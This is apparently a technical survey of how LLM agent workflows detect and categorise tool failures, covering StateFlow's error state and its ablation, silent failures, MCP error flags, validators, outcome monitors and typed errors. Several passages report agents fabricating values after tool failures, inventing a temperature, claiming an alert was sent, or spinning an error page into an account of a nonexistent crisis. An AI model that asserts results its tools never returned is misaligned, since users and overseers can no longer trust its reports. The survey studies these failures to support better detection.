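# Error states and failure handling in LLM agent workflows: coarse and fine failure categories

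## Background: agent workflows, states and failures

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools to do things like search the web, run code, query a database or send an email. Tools can fail for the same reasons as any other software, and the model can also cause failures, for example by misspelling a table name or leaving out an argument. The developer has to decide how the program responds to these failures. Error handling is an old subject in software engineering, but agents complicate it because some of the steps, and often the choice of the next step, come from a model whose output is not fully predictable.

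### The agent loop

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Many systems combine the two. In the broad sense, an agent workflow is any program that repeatedly calls a language model and tools, where rules fix part of the order of the calls and the model chooses the rest.

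A model only produces output, so it cannot open a database itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary code then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model takes another turn. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or when it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

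*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants the names and grades of all the high schoolers in a database. The agent first queries a guessed table name, "high_schoolers", and the database returns an error because no such table exists. The agent then requests a list of tables, finds one called "highschooler", looks up its columns, runs a corrected query and submits the answer. The run takes five model turns, one of which fails. Recovery needs no special code because the error message is added to the conversation, and the model uses it to choose the next action.

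### Workflows as state machines

The run above follows ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. One prompt covers the whole task, so at every turn the model receives the same instructions plus the full history of the run, and it has to infer how much of the task is done.

The alternative is to write the order down in code, and the standard way to do that is with a finite state machine. It has a finite set of states S, a start state s₀, a set of final states F and a transition function δ, which takes the current state and the latest input and returns the next state. The machine is in exactly one state at a time. For example, a subway turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.

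To fit a language model into this scheme, Wu and colleagues replace the single input with the whole history of the run:

δ : S × Γ* → S

Here Γ* is the list of messages so far, including prompts, model replies and tool outputs. A state is then a named stage of the workflow that fixes what instructions and tools come next, and a transition is a rule that moves the workflow from one state to another. The rule can be as crude as searching the last output for the word "Error", or it can be another call to a model. For the database task, the transitions look roughly like this:

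| Current state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Init | The program lists the tables | Observe |
| Observe | The model inspects a table successfully | Solve |
| Solve | A query runs successfully | Verify |
| Verify | The model submits the answer | End |
| Observe, Solve, Verify or Error | The output is an error message | Error |
| Error | The model inspects a table successfully | Solve |
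| Error | A query runs successfully | Verify |

In this version, the program always lists the tables before the model writes a query, so the model is less likely to guess a table name. The state called Error is an error state, which the workflow enters when a step fails and which has its own instructions or actions for recovering.

(The vocabulary varies. LangChain's *Thinking in LangGraph*, a guide to a library for building agents, calls the stages "nodes" and uses "state" for the memory they share.)

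*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests a question closely related to whether keeping the order of steps in code rather than in the prompt makes a difference. Its agents worked through a simulated procurement project. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and brought up finished ones again, and the agent had to carry out each eligible step exactly once. With only the conversation to go on, Qwen3-235B got 38% of episodes entirely right. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised that to 55%. A state machine that issued an explicit instruction at each turn raised it to 84%, and one that also blocked forbidden steps raised it to 98%.

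Those figures are for the model without step-by-step reasoning. When it reasoned at every turn, the gaps narrowed and the two state-machine versions no longer differed significantly. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise a cue in free text, a smaller model did worse with the state machine's decisions enforced than with the conversation alone. So code helps most where a rule can determine what is allowed and the model often gets it wrong. Similar caution applies to error states, since code can recognise some failures easily and others hardly at all.

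### Signals, categories and actions

A failed step may produce a failure signal, which is something the workflow can observe, such as an exception, an error code or a rejected check. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, for example, the program sends the model the error text and a flag, "is_error", that marks the call as failed. The failure category is the label the workflow gives the failure to choose a response. The recovery action is that response, which may be to retry, repair the arguments, substitute another tool, replan, roll back, ask a person or stop.

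Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, put the relation into a formula:

R = π(S, x, C, B)

The policy π picks a recovery action R based on the record of the run so far (S, which is not a stage in this notation), the signal x, the category C and the remaining recovery budget B, which limits the attempts, time and cost of recovery. The workflow observes x but usually has to infer C, and the inference can be wrong.

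The missing-table error from the earlier example is a clear signal, but it could have several causes. The model may have misspelled the name, the program may have connected to the wrong database, or somebody may have dropped the table. Listing the tables helps the model correct a misspelling but doesn't fix the other two problems. One cause can also produce several signals. For example, an overloaded server may refuse a connection on one attempt and time out on the next.

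Even a correct failure category may not determine how the program should respond. A timeout is often a transient error, which should clear if the program repeats the same call. Repeating a read is safe because reading is idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the program does it once or several times. Repeating a call that records a payment could record it twice, since the first attempt may have gone through before the connection dropped.

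A program that retries everything will recover from a brief network fault without diagnosing it, but will waste its budget retrying a call with a malformed argument. Suresh Babu and Agrawal call the second case recovery mismatch, meaning that the recovery action does not address the cause.

Failure categories can be coarse, with a few broad labels, or fine, with many narrow ones. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, provides both in the five-character code attached to every error message. The first two characters give the error's class, and the last three give the specific condition within it. According to the documentation, a program that does not recognise the full code might still infer what to do from the class. This is often reasonable for class 08, which covers connection problems, because trying to reconnect is a sensible first step. Class 42 is much less helpful because its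 more than forty codes include errors that need different responses, such as "syntax_error", "undefined_table" and "insufficient_privilege". The model can rewrite a bad query or look up the right table name, but it cannot fix a missing permission by rewriting the query. A broad label is good enough for recovery when the errors it covers call for the same action.

### Explicit and silent failures

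All of this requires an error signal, which an explicit failure provides. A silent failure is a wrong result that produces no error signal, and it is easy to encounter in ordinary commercial services.

In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent one data service four calls that differed only in two filters. With seniority "vp" and employee range "51,200", the service reported 28,417 results. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it reported none. With the range written "51-200", it reported 160,884, the same number as with no range, so the server had evidently ignored the filter. All four replies had status 200, the HTTP code for success, and none had an error field. An agent that receives zero results cannot tell from the reply whether no one matches or the service failed to interpret the query.

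Definitions of a silent failure differ slightly. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) applies the term to exchanges with a tool in which the call appears successful, the information is not good enough for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the problem. Suresh Babu and Agrawal count a failure as silent when a bad result gets through the workflow undetected. Their definition is more useful for design because it makes silence depend on the checks in place. For example, if the program compared each count with the unfiltered count, it could flag the ignored filter above, and the failure would no longer be silent.

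Agents detect explicit errors more often than plausible wrong results. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injected at most one fault per run. Three of the four fault types gave an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth replaced the tool's real result with a plausible wrong one. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong result.

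The 58.8% figure probably overstates the agents' performance. In runs with no injected fault, agents still reported a problem 26.8% of the time, partly because the test environments produce genuine errors. The measure is also somewhat noisy, since another model judged the agents' reactions and agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of a sample. That noise is unlikely to explain the gap of more than thirty points between the two rates.

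*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that how often agents asserted values their tools had not returned depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it receives it, before any retry. This is a problem for every kind of error state, however well designed, because the workflow can't enter one without a failure signal. Instead, it continues to its next normal state with bad data.

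### A failed step and a failed task

An agent can complete a task despite a failed step, or fail the task even though every step appeared to work. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) follow the literature on dependable computing in defining an error as an incorrect system state that may lead to failure, and a failure as a departure from the service the user required. They examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop applications and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help.

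Recovery was associated with higher task completion only when agents recovered from every error. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. These observational figures do not show that recovery caused completion, since easier tasks may allow more of both. Some of the errors cannot have mattered much, because about a fifth of the runs with no recovery still reached their goal. A workflow that repairs most of its failed steps may complete few extra tasks, so a "recovery rate" means little unless the reader knows whether it counts repaired steps or completed tasks.

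### One error state or several

Once the workflow has a signal of failure, it can send every failure to one error state, as in the database example, where the model goes back to exploring the tables whatever went wrong. Or it can sort failures into categories and give each its own recovery action. LangChain recommends a version of the second approach: retrying network faults automatically, returning tool errors to the model, pausing for the user when information is missing, and letting unexpected errors surface for the developer.

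Some designs fall in between. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computer simulations, a failed check sends the agent to a state where it revises its work. If the agent itself fails, the workflow moves from whatever state it is in to a single exception state, which pauses the run.

The main argument for a single error state is that it is simple. It is quick to build, can catch failures nobody anticipated, and needs no diagnosis that might be wrong. A capable model given the raw error message may find the right repair unaided, as the agent did with the misnamed table.

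Having several failure categories can help a workflow avoid the wrong response. Retrying an action after permission is refused uses up the recovery budget, and repeating a payment can do damage. If the program can identify the failure, it can rule out such actions before the model chooses one. But each added category needs a rule for recognising it and a response that works, and somebody has to maintain both as the tools change. Wu and colleagues, whose design has a single error state, acknowledge that handling different errors separately might give better control but makes the workflow more complex to define.

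## A single error state and what it contributes

The database workflow described above comes from StateFlow, a 2024 framework that later designs still cite as their template for running an agent as a state machine. StateFlow also reports a test with the error state removed, apparently the only published test of its kind. Most of the direct evidence that an error state helps therefore comes from one experiment on a language model that is now several generations old.

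### How StateFlow works

Wu and colleagues define a workflow by six components, ⟨S, s₀, F, δ, Γ, Ω⟩. The first four are the usual parts of a state machine, and Γ is the set of messages a run can produce. The sixth, Ω, is a set of output functions, each of which reads the whole history and adds one message to it:

ω : Γ* → Γ

Every state has its own list of output functions. In Solve, the program calls the model with the Solve instructions and then runs the SQL command the model wrote. The Error state does the same with different instructions. Both states follow the same rules after a successful query, so Error is mostly a different prompt that the model receives after a failure.

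The program runs as a loop:

1. Add the task to the history and enter the start state.
2. Run the current state's output functions in order, adding each result to the history.
3. Use δ to choose the next state.
4. Stop if that state is final or if the run has reached its cap on transitions. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the experiments, an agent could interact with the database at most ten times. Without this cap, an agent that kept writing bad queries could stay in Error forever. The cap limits recovery only crudely because it covers the whole run, so every failed query left one fewer turn for useful work.

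The database workflow detects failed commands by searching the output for an error string, without calling a model. This takes little compute and is reliable as long as the database reports its errors in a recognisable form. A query that runs but returns the wrong rows produces no error string, so only the Verify state, where the model checks its own output, can catch it.

StateFlow doesn't require an error state. In a tutorial for AutoGen, a library for building agents, Wu and colleagues show a workflow that writes code to retrieve research papers. If the code fails, the transition function finds "exitcode: 1" in the last message and repeats the stage by sending the work back to the agent that wrote the code.

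### A missing table, state by state

The misspelled table name "high_schoolers" in the earlier example came from a ReAct prompt, but a model running under StateFlow could make the same mistake even after seeing the list of tables. (The Solve instructions even contain a sample query that uses this name.) If it did, the run would go like this:

- Init: The program runs SHOW TABLES, which returns "friend", "highschooler" and "likes".
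- Observe: The model runs DESC highschooler, which lists the columns of that table. The command succeeds, so the workflow moves to Solve.
- Solve: The model asks for the name and grade columns from "high_schoolers". The database replies that no such table exists, and the workflow moves to Error.
- Error: The model reads the message and either inspects a table again, which leads back to Solve, or corrects the query, which leads to Verify. If the new command also fails, the workflow stays in Error.
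- Verify: The model checks that the output answers the question and contains no extra columns, then submits it.
- End: The run stops.

In the Error state, the model is instructed to explain why the query failed and say whether it needs more information or can fix the query now. The instructions include sample thoughts about a column that doesn't exist and a table mistaken for a column. So this single error state already involves some diagnosis and a choice between two recovery actions. The model does both in free text, and the workflow never records a failure category.

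### Removing the error state

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the change in performance. Wu and colleagues ran their ablation with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the database half of InterCode, a benchmark in which agents run commands in a live environment and read the results. The database half has 1,034 questions, ranging from "Give the city and country of the Alton airport" to queries that combine several tables.

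| Version | Tasks solved | Commands that failed | Turns per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full workflow | 63.73% | 6.82% | 5.67 | $3.82 |
| Without Verify | 62.28% | 5.96% | 5.18 | $3.68 |
| Without Error | 58.80% | 11.6% | 5.72 | $4.05 |
| Without Observe | 57.83% | 17.0% | 6.00 | $4.64 |

Without the Error state, the agent solved 51 fewer tasks and cost 6% more to run. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of turns gives roughly 400 failed commands across the benchmark with the state and 685 without it. The two versions give the model the same instructions until a command fails, so most of the extra failures must have happened when the agent tried again after an error and got another one. The Error state seems to have helped GPT-3.5 recover from errors in fewer attempts.

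Removing Observe hurt performance slightly more. The Solve instructions mention inspecting tables, so the agent could still do it, but no stage required it, and about one command in six failed. That version still had its Error state, which evidently couldn't make up for writing queries without looking at the columns first.

Another comparison suggests that preventing errors matters. Wu and colleagues rewrote the examples in the ordinary ReAct prompt so that each began by listing the tables, without adding any states. With GPT-3.5, failed commands fell from 16.3% to 3.82% and success rose from 50.68% to 57.74%. The rewritten prompt produced fewer failed commands than StateFlow but solved fewer tasks, so a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher success rate.

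StateFlow also did better than ReAct on InterCode's 200 Bash tasks, which involve finding and changing files from a command line. It solved 36.0% of them with GPT-3.5 and 39.0% with GPT-4, compared with 32.5% and 31.5% for ReAct. Its Bash workflow also has an Error state, but without an ablation, the gain can't be credited to any one state.

### What the ablation compares

Each figure in the table appears to come from a single run, so some of the differences may be noise. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports three runs of the same database agent, in which about a fifth of tasks changed outcome between any two runs. If StateFlow's tasks flipped at that rate, independently and equally often in each direction, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. This is only a rough guide because the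 models and settings differ, but it suggests that the 4.9-point loss from removing Error is probably real, while the 1.5-point loss from removing Verify could easily be chance. The one-point gap between removing Error and removing Observe is also too small to show which state matters more.

A bigger problem is that removing the Error state also removes its prompt. Without Error, the agent relies on Verify to correct mistakes, but the Verify instructions are about whether an output answers the question and don't explain how to read an error message. Wu and colleagues didn't replace the lost advice on errors, whereas Solve covered some of the missing guidance in the other two ablations. When they removed Verify, they added a sentence to Solve telling the model to submit, and when they removed Observe, Solve already mentioned inspecting tables.

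Khoeurn and colleagues show how an ordinary ablation can mislead. Their agent had a tool that translated structured requests into SQL, and the translated SQL was the only place where the agent could see the real names of tables and columns. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of databases, the agent solved 64.8% of tasks with the tool and 58.2% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When they replaced the tool with a simple lookup that returned the names and translated nothing, success rose to 83.1%. Access to the names had raised success by 24.9 points, and having to get them through the translator had lowered it by 18.3. The ordinary ablation showed only the net difference of 6.6 points.

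The equivalent test for StateFlow would remove the Error state and attach its instructions to the database's error message. If success stayed near 63.73%, the benefit would come from the instructions, and a developer could get it in a plain agent loop. If success fell towards 58.80%, the separate state itself would be contributing. Wu and colleagues tried a variant that adds each state's instructions to the conversation instead of keeping them in a separate system message. It solved 60.83% of tasks with GPT-3.5 and 70.41% with GPT-4, against 63.73% and 69.34% for the standard version. But this variant kept all the states, so it doesn't separate the effect of the Error state from that of its instructions.

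Wu and colleagues also argue that the Error state matters most on difficult queries. Among the tasks the agent solved, 9% of the easy ones and 20% of the "extra hard" ones had passed through Error. This correlation is fairly predictable, because harder queries produce more errors and would lead to more visits even if the state did nothing useful.

The percentages also leave out the tasks the agent failed. It solved 87.9% of easy tasks but only 36.7% of extra-hard ones. Tasks that were both solved and routed through Error make up nearly the same share of all tasks at each level, about 8% of easy ones and 7% of extra-hard ones. Working out how often a run succeeded because of the Error state would require the number of unsolved tasks that also visited it and, ideally, ablation results for each difficulty level.

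### The remark about separate error types

The case for finer categories in StateFlow rests on the remark, in its design guidelines, that handling errors separately might give better control but complicates the model. This is a reasonable design judgement, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it. Their ablation compares one error state with none, and a result in favour of one says nothing about whether three or ten would do better. (A household-task workflow in the same paper did improve when it went from seven states to ten, but the additions split up ordinary steps and not errors.)

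One way to test the idea would be to replace the single Error state with three. A missing table could lead to a state that lists the tables again, an unknown column to one that inspects the relevant table, and a syntax error to one that only rewrites the query. For a fair comparison, the single Error state would need to contain the same advice for all three cases. Otherwise, the version with more states would also have better instructions, and the result would have the same flaw as the original ablation.

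With GPT-4, dividing StateFlow's error state more finely could not have helped with most of the tasks the agent left unsolved. Only 1.89% of commands failed, or around 100 in the whole benchmark, so at most about 100 tasks can have included a failed command. The agent left 317 tasks unsolved, so in more than 200 of them it must have submitted a wrong answer or run out of turns without receiving an error message, which means an error state triggered by such messages would never have been entered.

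The benefit of the Error state may have shrunk as models improved. Under the same workflow, GPT-4 produced about a quarter as many failed commands as GPT-3.5, so the Error state had much less to repair. Wu and colleagues ran the ablation only on GPT-3.5, so the size of the benefit is unknown even for GPT-4.

### Later designs

Like StateFlow, *MarkovSim*, the simulation system from October 2026, uses a state machine, but it divides the Error state's job between two states. In REFINEMENT, the agent revises work that failed a check. EXCEPTION is a pause that the workflow can enter from any state when the agent itself fails. On entering REFINEMENT, the program discards the conversation and builds a short new context from saved files, whereas after EXCEPTION it resumes the interrupted state with the conversation intact. This difference makes sense because a failure of the agent is no reason to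 doubt the simulation work it had already done, so at least in this system, the two failure categories call for clearly different recovery actions.

EXCEPTION's contribution is still unknown. *MarkovSim* passed 16 of 18 runs using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and entered REFINEMENT 134 times, but the paper did not test a version without either state and lists ablations as future work. Both failed runs involved a fault that had passed the checks on its own step. In one, the agent reported a stress value with the wrong sign, and the workflow did not detect the error.

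Other recent designs have no separate error state. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for a database agent that stores the error message and the number of attempts as data. After each check, a short function reads both. If there is no error, the workflow continues. If there is an error and attempts remain, the workflow returns to the query-writing stage with the error message. Otherwise, it stops and reports failure. The model therefore has the error message when it writes the next query, and recovery has its own limit on attempts. The recipe comes from a practical guide, not an experiment, so it doesn't show whether this simpler loop works as well as an error state.

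*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more elaborate approach, in which agents follow a "runbook", a file that sets out the phases of the work and the checks needed to leave each one. The runbook can send a run to a repair state when tests fail, or to a waiting state when the agent needs an outside service or a person's approval. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% with this system, against a published score of 83.1% without it. The runbook also contains lessons from earlier failures on the same benchmark, and Qin and colleagues say that their results don't separate the effect of the state machine from the effect of these lessons, which is the same difficulty as with StateFlow's Error prompt.

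Newer tests of whether dividing a task into states helps at all have had mixed results. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared single-state and multi-state agents that investigate security incidents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the multi-state version solved 70.0% of the memory forensics questions, compared with 45.9% for the single-state version. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also did better with several states.

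*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 held customer-service conversations with simulated users, either guided step by step by a state graph or with the whole procedure in one prompt. The graph version failed in 24% of travel bookings, 9% of technical support cases and 17% of insurance claims, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% for the single prompt. Claude Sonnet also judged the conversations and might have favored the less scripted text that the single prompt produced, but GPT-4.1, a model from a different company, also gave the single-prompt version higher marks for completing the task.

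That paper's evidence doesn't fully support applying its title to error states. Dennis and colleagues traced many of the failures to the extra model calls that chose the next step, which sometimes skipped a phase or looped. StateFlow avoids that risk because it enters its Error state by matching a string, but an error state that needed a model to tell one kind of failure from another would face it.

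Neither study removed an error state on its own, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the StateFlow ablation on a current model. A repeat could well find a smaller effect, because newer agents often recover without help, which leaves fewer errors for a dedicated error state to fix. Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors and found that the three models that operated desktop applications resolved between 46% and 66% of their own errors, while the model that only used websites resolved 33%.

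## How a workflow detects a failure and assigns it a category

StateFlow's database workflow only has to recognise rejected SQL commands, and the database marks each one with an error string. An agent with many tools gets less uniform evidence. Some tools raise an exception, while others report the failure in ordinary text or return a wrong number that looks right. The workflow has to detect a failure and then categorise it, and often it has only enough evidence to detect it.

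### Exceptions, status codes and flags

The most direct evidence of a failure comes from the code that ran the tool. A network call that times out raises an exception whose type identifies the problem. A web service returns a status code such as 403 (access refused) or 503 (temporarily unavailable). A workflow can read these signals with very little compute and without calling a model, but they only cover failures that the tool detected.

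Some detail can also be lost before it reaches the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of its specification, defines two ways to report errors. A protocol error has a numeric code and indicates a problem with the request, such as the name of a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error, such as a failed API call or a date out of range, arrives as an ordinary result with the flag "isError" set to true and an explanation in text. The program on the agent's side should pass tool execution errors to the model so it can correct its call.

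In the Model Context Protocol, the "isError" flag on a tool result is a yes-or-no signal that the call failed. According to *Errors*, a guide to the protocol's official TypeScript library, the library catches almost any exception that a tool throws and puts its message in the text of an "isError" result. A timeout and a missing record therefore reach the agent in the same form, and only the wording of the message distinguishes them.

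Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, measured how much a program can learn from what is left. Mehan caused 21 failures on ten servers, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending arguments of the wrong type:

| What a program can determine | From typed fields alone | After interpreting the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
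| The broad kind of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs repair | 0 | 18 |

Three of the failures looked like successes because the typed fields didn't report the error described in the text. Eight had the protocol error code −32602, for invalid parameters. Five of these came from calls to unknown tools and three from bad arguments, so the code shows that the request needs repair but not whether to look for another tool or fix an argument.

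The sample is small, Mehan coded it alone, and it contains no timeouts or rate limits. But MCP has no standard field for the cause of a tool execution error, which at least partly explains the zero for specific causes. The workflow usually has to interpret text to get a finer category.

### Schema validators

A schema is a machine-readable description of what data should look like, including its fields and their types. A validator can check the model's arguments against a schema before a tool call and check the tool's result afterwards. It runs quickly and catches missing fields or text where a number belongs, but somebody has to write the schema, and a wrong value of the right type still passes.

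*1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, gives the example of a flight-booking tool. A schema can require the departure date to have a certain format, but the tool's own code has to check that the date is in the future. MCP also lets tools declare a schema for their results, but the TypeScript library skips this check on any result marked as an error, so a result schema doesn't make error messages more consistent.

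Validators can also reject a correct result because of its format. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested compressed language models on weather tasks written in Polish. In some runs, the model called the right tools and calculated the correct average temperature, 46.4, but returned it as a number when the schema required text. The validator discarded the answer, and the run was logged as having no final answer. A workflow that used this label to handle the failure might repeat the whole calculation, when converting the number to text would have been enough.

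### Silent failures and checks on results

Silent failures never trigger the error state, so they can last a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent. In each incident, something was wrong for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator looked healthy. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. In one case, a logging bug saved an HTTP error page in place of the model's input data, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened.

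The agent had 4,286 unit tests and hundreds of other checks, but 67 checks had been running empty commands for months and so could not have detected anything. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check works. (This is one system, and the incidents were chosen because they were silent, so the 70% figure doesn't show how common silent failures are.)

To catch a plausible wrong result, a program needs some expectation to compare it with. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) generates these expectations automatically by searching fault-free runs for rules that always held. For example, a rule might be that a price is positive, or that the identifier in a result matches the one in the request. When a later result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result unchanged and attaches a "receipt", a short note that the agent can use or ignore. The receipt names the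 broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover.

The receipts were tested on ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects faults into multi-step tool tasks. Four models each attempted 80 tasks in which a tool returned a wrong result without reporting an error. With the receipts, completed runs rose from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). A fifth model, from another company, completed 20 of 80 tasks, up from 5.

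The learned rules were also much better than a schema at telling faults from good results. On ToolMaze's harder tasks, they flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of good results, whereas an earlier schema-only check flagged 55% of silent faults and 18% of good results. If 50 of every 1,000 results were wrong, the schema check would catch about 28 of them and raise 171 false alarms, while the learned rules would catch about 40 and raise 13. In a direct comparison on one model, this advantage did not significantly increase task completion. The model completed 25 of 80 tasks with receipts triggered by learned rules, 21 with receipts triggered by schemas, and 13 without receipts.

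The most useful part of the receipt was the list of tools. Receipts without it did no better than no receipt, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A generic warning did about as well as one that named the broken rule, although the test could have missed a difference smaller than about 18 points. The agents seem to have benefited from learning that a result was suspect and where else to look, but there's no sign that a precise diagnosis helped.

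How much receipts helped depended on the fault. On a retail benchmark, they raised one model's completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks when an order had an impossible status. When the payment didn't match the item total, completion stayed at 35 of 50. Most tasks with the payment fault could be completed despite it. On fault-free ToolMaze tasks, false alarms coincided with five extra successes and five extra failures.

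The monitor also misses many faults that don't resemble its rules. It flagged only about 46% of faults modelled on the incidents that Wu documented. It caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values, such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. Every test of recovery used injected faults, so the benefit in ordinary use, where most results are fine, is still unknown.

### Repetition and lack of progress

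A workflow can also detect a failure from the pattern of a run, for example by counting identical calls or steps without progress. These monitors need little more than a counter and no knowledge of the tools, but they react only after the agent has wasted several steps.

A monitor that looks for identical repeated calls may catch very few failures. In Kraishan's trials with injected faults, agents made three or more identical calls in a row in 0.8% to 1.8% of trials, depending on the fault. They called the same tool three or more times in a row, usually with changed arguments, in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials. A monitor that ignored the arguments would fire far more often, but it would also interrupt sensible attempts to correct a call. Kraishan didn't measure repetition in fault-free runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

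Running out of steps was an even weaker sign of a fault. Agents reached the limit of 15 tool calls in 23.2% of fault-free trials and 24.8% to 31.7% of trials with a fault. A workflow that treated the limit as evidence of a broken tool would usually be wrong about the cause.

Some failures are too short for a progress monitor to catch. In Prejzner's study, the most compressed version of an 11-billion-parameter model failed 64 of 67 tasks. In 37 of those failures, it answered at the first step without calling any tool, nearly always inventing a temperature, a forecast or an alert it had supposedly sent. A smaller model derived from the 11-billion-parameter one, compressed slightly less, used up its step limit in 27 of its 36 failures. A progress monitor would help with the second model, but the first needs a rule that rejects an answer if the agent hasn't called the required tool.

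### A model that reads the recent steps

A model can compare a result with everything earlier in the run, so it might detect a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity even without a rule about fuel. In a plain agent loop, the agent already does this checking, but Kraishan found that it misses plausible wrong values far more often than explicit errors.

The more detailed results suggest that agents mostly react to the error message. Detection was almost identical for timeouts (91.6%), missing tools (91.2%) and renamed parameters (91.2%), even though each calls for a different response. Telling two models to check every result barely changed their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points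 more often and recovered about equally often.

Across all fault types, agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% where they didn't. Within a single fault type, agents recovered more often when they noticed the fault, but this association weakened once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

The way recovery is measured adds to the difficulty. An agent "recovered" if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. The rate for wrong values was 60.4%, but this measure can miss the harm they cause, because an agent that read a wrong value and reported it to the user could still leave the environment in the right state.

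A separate reviewer model can be expensive. Panthi and Abdelfattah adapted one that examined each proposed tool call and could ask for up to five revisions. It raised the cost of a run by 498% and increased completion by 3.75 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Receipts increased completion by 15 points and raised the cost by 7%. This isn't quite a fair test of using a reviewer to detect failures, because the reviewer judged the agent's next call, not the result the agent had just received.

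Models can also label failures after a run. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to classify failed runs from their output and logs. These labels can help a developer decide what to fix, but they come too late to help the workflow choose a recovery action.

### Typed errors

The methods so far mostly infer the category from outside. The component that failed may know more, and a typed error lets it report the category itself. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, adds typed errors to the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), which agents use to hand tasks to other agents. In place of a string such as "something went wrong", the failing side returns a category, a severity, a flag for whether to retry, and optionally any partial output. There are seven categories:

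| Category | Retry? | Severity | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Yes | Error | Retry, or send the task to another agent |
| Transport | Yes | Warning | Retry after increasingly long waits |
| Session | Yes | Error | Re-establish the session |
| Capability | No | Error | Choose a different agent |
| Policy | No | Fatal | Escalate the broken contract |
| Quality | No | Warning | Accept the result with a warning |
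| Identity | No | Error | Treat as an authentication failure |

The retry flag is the coarsest useful division of failures. A program uses it to decide whether to retry or stop, and uses the category to decide what else to do. With only the flag, the program might resend a request over an expired session and fail again. Severity is separate from both the flag and the category. For example, transport and quality problems are both warnings, but the program should retry only after a transport problem.

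Returning partial output with an error can save work. Suppose one agent asks another for a summary and allows 6,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write), but the summary uses 8,200. Under a strict contract, the program that checks the result returns a policy error with the summary attached. The first agent can then accept the summary anyway or try a cheaper agent.

The "runtime" label still allows two different responses, and a retry flag doesn't guarantee that repeating the call is safe. The scheme also relies on the failing component to label its errors correctly. Prakash's experiments don't show whether typed errors improve recovery, because they study how to choose between agents that exaggerate their own quality.

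### When several labels fit

MCP used to have two overlapping error categories. "Invalid arguments" counted as a protocol error and "invalid input data" as a tool execution error. A departure date in the past fit both, and developers classified it differently. When a server reported it as a protocol error, the model never saw the explanation, and Model Context Protocol reports that the coding assistant Cursor would typically send the same bad date three times. Merging the categories fixed this and lost nothing useful, because both kinds of error need the same response, which is to show the model the message.

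If the responses differ, merging won't work and the workflow needs an order of precedence. The usual method is to check the rules in a fixed order and stop at the first match. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, built a classifier of this kind:

1. Look for an explicit failure flag, such as "isError".
2. If there is none, apply rules written for particular coding agents, or for other programs, check whether the result begins with a standard error text.
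3. If the result is a failure, search its text for words that mark it as unrecoverable, then transient, then fixable.
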